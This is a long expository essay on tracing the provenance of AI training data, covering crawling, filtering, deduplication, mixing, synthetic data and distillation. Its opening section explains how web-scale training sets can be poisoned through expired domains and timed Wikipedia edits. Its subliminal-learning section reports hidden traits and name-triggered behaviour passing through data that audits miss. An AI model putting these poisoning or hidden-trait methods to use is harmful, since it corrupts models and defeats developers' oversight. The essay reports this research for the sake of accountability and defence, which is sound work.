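*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between listing an image and downloading it. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. The researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on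 their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack, but ordinary changes were very common. About nine months after LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its images no longer closely matched the originals.

Hashing each image at collection fixes this problem. The maintainer publishes the hash along with the image's address, and the download program discards any image that does not match. Six datasets adopted such hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The method works only if the hash covers the image itself and the download program checks it. LAION-5B, a larger list, came with hashes of the addresses and captions, so an attacker could replace an image without changing them. Two older face datasets had image hashes, but nearly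 all the download programs ignored them.

The hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its images. Carlini and colleagues had original copies of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring a match would have left only a third of the dataset.

Hashing can't detect tampering that happened before the maintainer collected a page. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles and copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit one just before it is copied. Editors might undo the change within minutes, but the snapshot would keep it, and every later copy of the snapshot would match its hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, if nothing else stopped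 the edits. An investigator who suspects such an edit needs to know when Wikipedia copied the article. The snapshots don't list that time, so the researchers had to estimate it from the edits that each snapshot included.

Text corpora are usually better off than lists of images because they can point to Common Crawl's archive instead of the live web. Common Crawl saves what each website's server sent in WARC files. *esCorpius* (2022) describes a Spanish corpus in which each text carries its own identifier and the name of its WARC file. The paper's example article had already disappeared from the web, but Common Crawl still had it. For the glossary, the crawl record should hold the address, the time of the visit, a hash of the raw page and its place in the archive.

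### What the extraction program leaves out

Extraction programs differ in what they keep as the main text of a page and what they discard as menus or advertisements. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) compared the output of three extraction programs on the same crawl with the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on the three programs' output scored between 44.0% and 44.7% on a set of standard tests, while the model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 40.6%.

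These averages don't show what happens to an unusual page. One of the programs, jusText, drops pages that have no recognisable very common words, such as "the" and "of". A glossary of a language with a few thousand speakers is mostly single words, so jusText might drop it at a step that people don't usually think of as a filter.

*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built from 26 crawls of German university websites. Of the 1.88 billion saved web pages, 58% were lost during text extraction because the program failed or produced 300 characters or fewer. The paper gives the program's name, version and settings, so someone with the saved pages could repeat the step. For PDF files, the researchers joined the pages that a text-recognition program could read and recorded the outcome for each page. Without that record, if one page of a scanned glossary failed,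 a reader might think its compiler had left those words out.

### Why a quality score needs its context

A quality filter scores each text and rejects those below a threshold. Often only the texts that pass are kept. To explain why the glossary passed or failed, the company would have to keep a record of its score, the threshold used that day, and the version of the scoring program.

The version matters because a scoring program learns to judge quality from examples. Ettinger and colleagues trained the one for Olmo 3 to favour text that resembled, among other things, forum answers and conversations with chatbots. The glossary, a two-column list of words, doesn't look much like either. They then ranked the pages within each of 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands, so a page's band depends on the other pages in its topic. If the next crawl added a million higher-scoring pages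 on the same topic, the unchanged glossary could drop a band.

Filtering thresholds may depend on human judgement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, used a small language model to measure how predictable each text was, looked at samples of the less predictable ones, and set a threshold by hand for each dataset. Nobody could work out those thresholds from the program alone.

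Language filters vary in the same way. FineWeb2, a large multilingual web corpus, counts a page as German only if the language detector's confidence is at least 0.82. FinePDFs, a related corpus of PDFs, requires an average confidence of about 0.4 across a document's pages. A page that is half English and half a rare language could easily pass one filter and fail another.

The first round of filtering for Olmo 3 rejected about 214 billion documents. If the company in our example had a complete manifest of the documents it kept, the linguist could look for the glossary's hash there. A missing hash would mean nothing unless she could reproduce the extracted text exactly, and even then it would not show which step had removed the glossary. A list of rejected pages, with the reason for each rejection, would be much more useful. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) calculated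 quality measures for every document before filtering on quality, so they had the information for such a list.

### Exact copies

To remove exact copies, a program hashes every text and keeps one text for each hash. In Olmo 3 this step removed two thirds of the filtered web pages, leaving 12.8 billion. Unless the developers save them separately, the addresses, dates and number of the removed copies are lost. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that pages with many copies tend to be of higher quality, but they accepted losing that information to get a clean corpus.

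When deduplicating, the Olmo team kept an arbitrary copy of each document. The method in *CORTEX* (2026) keeps the copy whose file comes first alphabetically, so renaming a folder could change which website the record gives as the glossary's source.

Developers also differ over what counts as identical. *CORTEX* standardizes spacing and removes invisible characters before hashing, so texts that differ only in those respects count as copies. Idahl and colleagues hash the text exactly as the extraction program produced it. Their 13.0 million PDF files with usable text all differed byte for byte, but contained only 10.6 million different texts. A record therefore has to show whether a hash covers the raw file, the extracted text or a cleaned-up version of that text.

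Developers can remove duplicates without losing their history. Idahl and colleagues reduced 786 million web texts to 111 million and recorded each text's addresses, capture times and number of appearances. They also linked each text to different versions served at the same address at other times.

### Near copies and MinHash

The five websites probably don't have identical copies of the glossary. One may have a different footer, and another may have corrected an entry. Developers usually look for such near copies with MinHash, a method the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), MinHash was part of the data preparation for GPT-3, Llama 3 and FineWeb2.

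The program cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two texts is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Comparing every pair among billions of texts would take far too long, so the program makes a short signature for each text by hashing every run and keeping only the smallest result.

The chance that two texts have the same smallest hash is *s*. Each run in the combined set from both texts is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two texts share that hash only if the run appears in both.

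The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into *b* bands of *r* results each. It flags two texts as near copies if they agree on every result in at least one band. They agree throughout a given band with probability s^r, so they fail to match in all *b* bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the program flags them is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − s^r)^b
```

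Li and colleagues used 20 bands of 13. For two texts with a similarity of 0.9, the chance of a match in any one band is 0.9^13, or about 0.254. The chance that none of the 20 bands matches is 0.746^20, or about 0.003, so the program flags the pair 99.7% of the time. The table compares this setting with the 14 bands of 9 that Hojel and colleagues used.

| Similarity *s* | Chance of a flag, 20 bands of 13 | Chance of a flag, 14 bands of 9 |
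|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 44% |

A few small edits can greatly reduce the similarity. Li and colleagues used runs of 24, which we take to mean 24 words. If an editor corrects six widely spaced words in a 1,000-word glossary, each correction changes 24 of its 977 runs. The old and new versions then share 833 of 1,121 runs, a similarity of 0.74, and the program would flag them as copies only about 35% of the time. With runs of five words, the similarity would be 0.94 and a flag would be almost certain. If the record contains only "near copies removed", the linguist can't tell whether both versions are likely to have survived. She needs the run length, the bands and the random seed for the hash functions.

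She also needs to know which texts the program compared. Hojel and colleagues removed near copies within each crawl, so a near copy from another crawl could survive. Ettinger and colleagues split the Olmo 3 corpus into 32 parts and searched each part separately. If they assigned pages to the parts at random, two near copies of the glossary had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept near copies from different datasets because they think some variety of style and format helps a model.

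Once a program has grouped the near copies, it has to choose one to keep. Datatrove, a common tool for this work, picks one at random by default. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a modified version that can keep every copy and label it with its group and the group's size. This version also stores a weight, based on the group's size, for sampling the data later.

Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent copy in each group of near copies. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same rule and reports that fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. Under this rule, the date on the surviving copy shows when a crawler last collected the text, which may be years after it first appeared. An investigator who mistook that date for the publication date could wrongly conclude that an older model was never trained on the glossary.

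Some developers also remove repeated passages from inside documents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, found the same menu of month names 156,000 times in Common Crawl. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more but kept at least one copy of each in the corpus. They also removed short stretches of text between two repeated passages. If a website had corrected one entry in the middle of a glossary that other sites had copied, this step could delete the correction along with the text around it. The rest of the page would stay in the corpus under its old address. To show the loss, a record would have to give the position of each cut, with a hash of the text before and after.

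### Writing down alternatives and combinations

A list of five addresses doesn't show whether all five sites were needed to supply the glossary to the corpus or only one. Database researchers can record this difference precisely. In 2001 Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan introduced why-provenance, which lists the sets of inputs that could each have produced a result. In 2007 Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced a more general form, the provenance polynomial. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) describes it as the most expressive of several related notations for databases.

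Each input gets a letter. A plus sign joins alternatives, and a multiplication sign joins inputs that were used together, as *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) explains. If sites *a* to *e* have identical copies of the glossary and deduplication leaves one text, that text has the provenance:

```
a + b + c + d + e
```

If site *c* withdraws its copy, we replace *c* with 0, and the expression becomes *a* + *b* + *d* + *e*. This is not zero, so the text stays in the corpus. The text is removed only if all five letters become 0.

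Suppose a program makes a single page by joining the first half of the glossary from *c* to the second half from *d*. The page's provenance is c·d. If *c* withdraws, this becomes 0·d = 0, and the program can no longer make the page, though the half from *d* may still be in the corpus as a separate text. Nguyen and colleagues make such combinations in practice when they group documents by website and pack several into one training example.

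In why-provenance, the five copies give five sets of one site each, while the joined page gives one set containing both *c* and *d*. *Query By Provenance* (2016) notes that why-provenance omits the polynomial's coefficients and exponents, so it does not record how many times an input was used. A flat list of sources loses more. In an example from *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023), a result needs one input together with either of two others, which we can write as a·b + a·c. A flat list gives only *a*, *b* and *c*, so a reader could not tell that the result survives without *b* but not without *a*.

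The same polynomial has several uses. If we replace every letter in a + b + c + d + e with 1, the sum is the number of copies, 5. If we instead replace each letter with the date the crawler saved that copy, the earliest date is when the text could first have entered the corpus. For a joined page such as c·d, we take the later of the two dates, because the program needs both halves.

A company might want this record to handle withdrawal requests. Suppose it kept only the address of the surviving copy, on site *e*, and the schoolteacher asks it to remove her glossary. The company deletes that text and blocks site *e*. The next crawl collects the other four copies and deduplication keeps one, so the glossary is back in the dataset. If the company had recorded all five addresses, it could block all five sites at once, though a sixth site might copy the glossary later.

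The notation fits exact copies best. If the copies differ slightly, a withdrawal may leave a different version of the glossary in the corpus, possibly without the six corrections. The notation is also harder to apply to rules that depend on what is missing, such as keeping a page only if no newer copy exists. *Data Flow Control* (2026) notes that researchers have no generally accepted form of provenance polynomial for operations such as subtracting one set of data from another. For those steps, the company would have to record the rule and the documents compared.

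### What the record would cost

A common objection is that nobody could keep a custody record for each document at web scale. We can estimate the storage these records would need for a corpus of ten billion documents, slightly larger than Olmo 3's pool of web text. Deduplication kept about a quarter of Olmo 3's filtered web pages, so we assume that each surviving text had four copies, including the one kept.

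The record of each copy needs about 80 bytes for the address, 8 for the time, 16 for its place in the crawl archive and 32 for a hash of the page. Each surviving text needs about 96 bytes for another hash, the quality scores and the program versions. Each page the filters rejected needs about 20 bytes for its place in the archive and a code for the reason.

| Record | Bytes each | Number | Total |
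|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of surviving texts | 136 | 40 billion | 5.4 terabytes |
| Surviving texts | 96 | 10 billion | 1.0 terabyte |
| Rejected pages | 20 | 214 billion | 4.3 terabytes |

The total is about 10.7 terabytes before compression, which would fit on one large hard disk. Longer addresses or more copies could double this estimate without changing the conclusion. The text itself would take up about 38 terabytes at Olmo 3's average document length. The raw pages would take up far more, since Common Crawl's archive runs to petabytes (thousands of terabytes), so the estimate depends on someone else continuing to store them.

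Idahl and colleagues have already kept most of such a record for nearly two billion saved pages and PDFs, doing much of the processing on a single large computer. Their project is less than a hundredth the size of Olmo 3's starting crawl, but storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of pages, so the objection is wrong about storage.

*Data Flow Control* reports that recording full polynomials slows down even simple database queries too much to be practical. Deduplicating whole documents is much easier to record because it needs only a growing list of sources for each text, but some of the methods that need the least computing can't produce even that. A Bloom filter, for example, is a compact table that shows whether a program has probably seen a text before, but not which earlier text it matched or where that text came from. Dolma's developers used one to remove repeated paragraphs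 from the corpus, which was used to train earlier Olmo models. In tests by Gowtham and colleagues, the best Bloom filter setting gave a model an average score of 49.2%, level with the best method that used MinHash, so test scores alone give developers little reason to choose MinHash, which could identify the copies.

The objection is also right if custody means that a person vouches for each item, as the evidence officers at the Hinton laboratory were supposed to do. One person would need more than 300 years to look at ten billion documents for one second each. At this scale, programs have to write the record, and people can check only samples of it.

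Published corpora already keep parts of such a record. FineWeb2 and FinePDFs include an address for each document, which Idahl and colleagues used to look for overlaps with their own corpus. German Commons does not include addresses. Ettinger and colleagues attached a hash of the text to each web document. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, lists news sources by licence and gives the number of documents from each of 52 crawls. An auditor can use those counts to see how much each crawl contributed, but would need a record for each document to find the glossary.

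A company that kept only the documents left after filtering and deduplication could try to recover the rest by rerunning its programs on Common Crawl's archive. This might work for the URLs of exact copies. For the other steps, the company would need the same program versions, thresholds, random seeds and file order, and it would have to label the result as a reconstruction.

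## Keeping account of sources after data are mixed

After filtering and deduplication, a company has a pool of text from several sources. It may then train on one page seven times and never on another, but a manifest of the pool lists both pages the same way.

### From weights to passes

Developers give each source a weight, which is the share of the training tokens that will come from it. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, multiply the weight by the length of the training run to get the number of tokens that a source supplies. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, then divide by the size of the source to get the number of passes over it:

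```
passes = weight × tokens in the run ÷ tokens in the source
```

Suppose a company trains a model on 400 billion tokens from two sources.

| Source | Size in tokens | Weight | Tokens trained on | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 billion | 0.6 | 240 billion | 0.8 |
| B | 50 billion | 0.4 | 160 billion | 3.2 |

If the glossary is in B, the company trains on it three or four times, but if it is in A, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the company never trains on it. This assumes that the program goes through each source in random order and repeats nothing until it has finished that source. If the program instead picks each document independently, the chance of never training on the glossary in A rises to about 45% (e^−0.8), though the list of files is the same in every case.

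For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report how many tokens were available from each source and how many were in the pretraining mix. The mix repeats computer code about three times, turning 137 billion available tokens into 409 billion. It includes 4.24 million of the 6.67 million available documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, leaving out more than a third. The larger Olmo 3 model stopped pretraining after 5.5 trillion of the mix's 5.93 trillion tokens, so it was not trained on about 7% of the mix.

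The weights used in training may differ from the planned ones. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a small model whose developers allowed at most four passes over any source and moved the excess to sources still below that limit. Suppose a 400-billion-token training run has planned weights of 0.6 for source A and 0.4 for source B, but B has only 30 billion tokens. Meeting B's planned weight would require 5.3 passes. A limit of four would cut B's contribution to 120 billion tokens and leave A to supply the other 280 billion, so the actual weights would be 0.7 and 0.3.

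The weight given to each source can also change during training. *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English models, was trained on up to six mixes in succession. The first was 70–80% web text, and later mixes raised the share of instruction-like text to about 20%. An average over the whole run would hide this order, which can matter. Qorib and colleagues found that models given translation pairs only at the start lost the ability to translate.

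An investigator who copies only the mixing weights can get the number of passes badly wrong. Suppose the company tests B's influence by training a small model on 4 billion tokens with the same mixing weights. The trial takes 1.6 billion tokens from B and need not repeat any of them. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) found that this difference in repetition between small trials and full runs changes which mix appears best. The company could restore the 3.2 passes by cutting B to 500 million tokens, but the glossary would then have only a 1 in 100 chance of being in the trial.

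### How packing cuts and combines documents

A model trains on windows of fixed length, so developers have to pack documents of different lengths into them. The simplest method is to join the documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals. If the glossary is 2,000 tokens long and each window holds 8,192 tokens, a cut falls inside the glossary about 24% of the time. If the cut separates the heading that names the language from the rest of the list, the second window contains word pairs without identifying their language.

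*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that looks for the best-fitting window for each document and so splits fewer documents. The AI company Reflection used another version of this method for a later stage of training its Beam model. That version keeps documents whole but discards any that are too long for a window, so a document can pass every quality filter and still be lost during packing.

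Packing also determines which documents share a window. A standard model's prediction of a token can depend on earlier text in the same window, even text from an unrelated document. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper about patient records, cites one study that improved language models by blocking this influence and another that improved them by putting related documents together. The glossary might teach a model more if it shared a window with a grammar of the same language.

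The document list for Olmo 3 includes every document that supplied at least one token, but it doesn't show whether the model trained on the whole document or only a fragment.

Reflection kept a much better record for Beam's pretraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection prepared all the windows in their exact order before training and labelled every stretch of tokens with its source document. A separate program then checked the labels, proportions and token counts. An investigator could use this record to find out how many times the glossary appeared, when it appeared, where it was cut and what was next to it.

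Such labels need little storage. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At Olmo 3's average of about 1,500 tokens per document, that would be about 16 billion stretches, and their labels, at 24 bytes each, would take up about 0.4 terabytes.

### Five custody models for goods

Traders in palm oil, timber and fuel also have to account for goods after mixing them. They often want to preserve a claim that nobody can check by looking at the goods, such as that the oil came from a sustainable plantation. ISO 22095, an international standard from 2020, treats chain of custody as the process of controlling goods and the information about them, rather than as the record alone. It defines five models:

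- **Identity preserved:** The goods come from a single source and keep their specified characteristics throughout. An example is palm oil from one certified source that companies keep apart from ordinary oil.
- **Segregated:** The goods may come from several sources, but all of them have the characteristic, and nobody may add goods without it. Companies can combine oil from several certified plantations.
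- **Controlled blending:** Companies mix goods with and without the characteristic, and know the proportion in the final product. A timber mill might make every board from 70% certified wood.
- **Mass balance:** Companies mix both kinds under set rules, but the proportion may be right only on average. One drum of palm oil may contain more certified oil than the next.
- **Book and claim:** The records can move separately from the goods. A company can buy a certificate for renewable gas while burning whatever comes through a shared pipeline.

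The palm oil examples follow the supply chain models of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which uses all of these except controlled blending. RSPO notes that with book and claim, the final product may contain no certified palm oil.

For example, a refinery using mass balance accounting buys 300 tonnes of certified palm oil and 700 tonnes of ordinary oil, mixes them, and loses 10% in processing. It may sell 270 of the remaining 900 tonnes as certified, although nobody can tell which tonnes came from the certified plantations. The basic rule, according to the certification company SGS, is that a company may not sell more sustainable palm oil than it bought.

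The rules for assigning the 270 tonnes greatly affect what the refinery can claim. ISO 22095-2, a 2026 standard for mass balance, covers a rolling-average method and a credit method. The refinery would describe all its oil as 30% certified under the first method, but could assign all 270 tonnes to one customer under the second. NewClimate Institute counts seven such decisions in the design of a mass balance system, so a buyer learns fairly little from the term "mass balance" alone.

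### Matching the models to training data

| Custody model | Counterpart in training data | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Text from one publisher, kept apart from all other text | Hypothetical example |
| Segregated | A corpus of licensed works only | Yes: the Common Pile is a corpus of openly licensed text |
| Controlled blending | Proportions that the developer fixes and checks before training | Largely: Reflection did this for Beam |
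| Mass balance | Total tokens from each source over the whole run | Largely: Ettinger and colleagues published these for Olmo 3 |
| Book and claim | Credits bought from publishers whose work the model may not have trained on | Analogy only |

The closest matches are similar only in how they keep accounts. ISO 22095 applies to materials and products but not to services as final outputs, so it might cover a dataset but would fit a chatbot's answers poorly. Certified palm oil also comes with outside inspection, but a developer's own table of token counts does not.

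A segregated corpus is the easiest of these to explain to a copyright holder, but it depends on the licences being genuine. If one of the five websites copied the glossary and put an open licence on it without asking the schoolteacher, the glossary would enter the corpus anyway.

Credits could make a mass balance misleading. Suppose a company trains three models on a trillion tokens each, and 30% of each model's tokens are licensed, for a total of 900 billion. If the company could credit all the licensed tokens to one model, as the refinery assigns its oil, it could advertise that model as "90% licensed", although only 30% of the model's training tokens were licensed.

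The comparison with palm oil fails in two other ways. A tonne of oil can be used only once, but a company can train on the same data repeatedly. In the first example, the company trained on 160 billion tokens from a source of 50 billion, which would suggest fraud in a palm oil account. An account of training data therefore needs separate columns for the size of each source and the number of tokens trained on.

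The second difference is that data is easier to trace. A refinery can't label each drop of oil, but Reflection could label every stretch of text, even after shuffling billions of documents together. Text becomes more like mixed oil during training, when many documents change the same weights and the labels do not carry over.

### A correct balance can still miss the glossary

Suppose the company replaces the glossary in B with 2,000 tokens of recipes and trains a second model. Both models take 240 billion tokens from A and 160 billion from B, so an auditor would correctly approve the same mass balance for both. But if the translation skill came from the glossary, only the first model would have it, and no table of shares would show the difference. At 3.2 passes, the glossary accounts for about 6,400 training tokens, or 0.0000016% of the run.

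Mass balance works for palm oil because every certified tonne supports sustainable farming equally well. Training text is less interchangeable. Shao and colleagues showed this in an experiment with bilingual documents, although they left out a whole class of documents rather than a single glossary.

Even the same text has less effect after many repetitions. In their study of more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues used a formula from earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) for how many fresh tokens a repeated source is worth. For a source of *D* tokens and *r* passes, with a constant *k* that they fit to the results, it is:

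```
D × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k)))
```

A mass balance counts every pass over the data equally, but repeated passes add less than fresh data. If *k* were 5, a figure we chose for illustration, the 160 billion tokens from B would be worth about 139 billion fresh ones, and twenty passes over a dataset would be worth about six times its size in fresh data.

Developers routinely use shares to predict capabilities, which is a serious objection to this argument. Chen and colleagues train many small models on different mixes, fit a formula that predicts each test score from the shares, and choose the mix with the best predicted average. In one experiment, a model trained on a mix chosen this way needed a third as many training steps to match one trained on the sources in proportion to their size. Shares therefore do carry information about broad skills such as coding and mathematics.

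But the predictions come from experiments that vary the shares, and a company's account of one finished run has no such comparison. The method also works on large groups of text rather than individual documents. Chen and colleagues use about three small models for each group, and their largest experiment had 64 groups. They would need billions of models to treat each document as its own group.

A record of token shares can help explain why a model is good at coding in general, but it is nearly useless for tracing a rare skill to one document. It helps the linguist mainly if it shows that a source supplied no tokens. Even then, the same glossary could have entered the data from another website and been recorded under a different source.

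### Where token shares are enough

Many people who want an account of training data aren't trying to trace a capability. A publisher that charges by the token needs accurate totals, but it doesn't need to know what the model learned from each article to calculate the bill. The contract does have to specify which tokens are billed. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, B would cost $50,000 if the company pays for the tokens it received and $160,000 if it pays for every token it trained on.

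Totals are also enough to check a promise such as "no more than 5% of the training text comes from social media", as long as the auditor can see how the company sorted its sources. Reflection checked Beam's proportions before training began, when mistakes were still easy to fix. For example, the developers of Daedalus-150M meant to set aside about 2% of each source for testing, but they mistakenly set aside 9.16% of one because they reserved whole files.

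Auditors also have to watch for double counting, a familiar problem in the fuel trade. AIB (2025), the European association of bodies that issue energy certificates, warned that the same volume of biomethane should not support both a certificate and a separate mass balance claim. An AI company could likewise count one batch of licensed text toward two models' totals. That would be correct if the company had trained both models on the text, but not if it had bought the right to train only one.

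## Fine-tuning data, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

A company can record the address and date of a crawled web page, but post-training examples often have neither. Developers assemble these examples from older datasets, reword the questions and have a model write new answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of its training text during the training run.

If the company's model learned to translate at this stage, the linguist might search the entire web crawl without finding the source. The model may have learned from practice sentences that another model wrote, in a dataset that somebody built from three others.

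### Datasets built from other datasets

Developers share many post-training datasets on Hugging Face, a website for models and data. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which compares more than 120 of them, describes their composition as opaque and their provenance as uncertain.

In *Tracing the Roots*, published in April 2026, Li, Shang and colleagues from the same Shanghai laboratory tried to reconstruct the links between such datasets. They started from 83 popular text datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code and science. For each one, AI agents read the description on Hugging Face and any linked papers, blog posts and code, then listed the datasets its makers had built it from, excluding any they had only mentioned or used for testing. The agents also recorded how the makers had changed the data, which passage supported each link, and how confident the agents were in it. The system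 discarded links in which the source was newer than the dataset supposedly built from it, and people checked the least certain links. The agents then repeated the process on every source they had found.

The resulting graph had 430 datasets joined by 971 links. General datasets had an average depth of about one step. Mathematics datasets averaged almost three because their makers keep reworking the same few collections of problems. One mixed dataset was nine steps deep.

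Separate branches of the graph often lead back to the same source. For example, the dataset open-instruct-v1 includes both self_instruct and Alpaca, which itself draws on self_instruct. Li and colleagues looked for examples whose instruction, input and answer all matched exactly, and found that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. A developer who made one pass over it would train on many examples at least twice. This is an extreme case, since only 17 of the 83 starting datasets had redundancy above 1%.

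Test questions can spread in the same way. Omni-MATH is a test of 4,406 olympiad-level problems. The training dataset Caco-1.3M contains 1,672 of them, or 37.95% of the test. They came from two datasets used to build Caco, one with 3,502 of the problems and the other with 2,554. A developer who checked only Caco's direct sources would not find Omni-MATH among them.

The counts for the two upstream datasets add up to more than 4,406, so the datasets must share at least 1,650 problems. If a problem reached Caco from both, its provenance polynomial is *a* + *b*, and removing only one of the datasets would not remove the problem.

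A graph reconstructed from documentation omits any source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to hide. If a description gives only a phrase such as "based on" another dataset, the agents guess what the makers did or default to the label "direct inclusion", which could make rewritten data look copied. The agents also make mistakes, and human reviewers may never see the ones they make with high confidence.

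Li and colleagues checked the leaked test questions against the files, which makes those counts much more reliable than the links alone. But exact matching misses reworded problems, so 37.95% is best read as a minimum. The graph is most useful for choosing which files to compare and for tracing rewritten data that a text search would miss. The makers of each dataset could have recorded the same links far more reliably by listing their sources, with versions and hashes, as they built it.

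### How distillation works

Many datasets in the graph come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In the simplest form, the teacher generates answers and the developer trains the student on them as ordinary text.

The student can also train on the teacher's probabilities. After the words "The capital of France is", a teacher might give "Paris" a probability of 97% and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The student learns to match those numbers, which contain much more information than the word "Paris" alone.

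In another version, the student model generates the text and the teacher model supplies only the probabilities. A manifest of that text would list nothing by the teacher, although the teacher's probabilities determined what the student learned from it.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to act as if it were obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

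Useful abilities can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, to 95.2% accuracy. The teacher then answered unrelated everyday instructions. The researchers removed any example with words about counting letters or spelling, which left 11,000. A student trained on those examples improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the counting test. In a slightly different version of the experiment, a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

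The same researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on this teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. A reviewer would have found no names and no French in the students' training data.

The effect has limits. The student in the counting experiment could already count letters a little, but when Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a new skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, the student learned the answer format from the teacher's text but none of the skill. It learned part of the skill only when they trained it on the teacher's probabilities. No student matched its teacher in any of the experiments. The Qwen teacher's letter-counting answers also did not improve a student built on a different model, Nemotron,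 even though that student learned to count letters well when the researchers trained it directly on the task.

Researchers disagree about how similar the teacher and student must be for transfer to occur. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), which used mostly much smaller models, did find transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. With number lists, though, it was usually far weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the chosen animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, with a median gain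 of 0.8 points.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary. Even so, we should not assume that synthetic data usually passes on hidden traits to any great degree. The experiments show that it can happen, mainly between closely related models, and companies often train a new model on its predecessor's outputs.

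### Why the record must name the generating model

Reading training data carefully may not reveal what a model will learn from it. Tang and colleagues tested where the signal in the number lists was by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a list. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A reviewer who checked these lists one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the signal is in the frequencies across thousands of lists.

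*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) also concludes that standard audits of training data would not catch subliminal learning. More generally, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

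So a record of synthetic data has to identify the model that generated the data as well as describe its content. A brand name such as "Qwen" is too vague, so the record should give a hash of the exact checkpoint, along with the model's instructions, its sampling settings and any later filtering of the data. The instructions matter because in the cat experiment the trait came from them, while the teacher's weights were ordinary. For distillation, the record should also show whether the student trained on the teacher's text or its probabilities.

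The lineage then has to include the teacher's own training data. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents containing statements of that preference. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the start left the teacher's preference about as strong, but students picked up much less of it. Testing the teacher's behaviour would not have revealed that difference.

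A trait can also pass visibly from one model to another. Suppose the company removes every copy of the glossary before training its next model, but has the old model write a million exercises for the new one. If some are translations from the language, the new model can learn from the glossary indirectly. A search of the new data for the glossary's text might find nothing, but if the record names the old model, the linguist can follow the link to that model's training data and find the glossary there.

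### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of tracing one habit through several models. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked the investigators to check for those words as well. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

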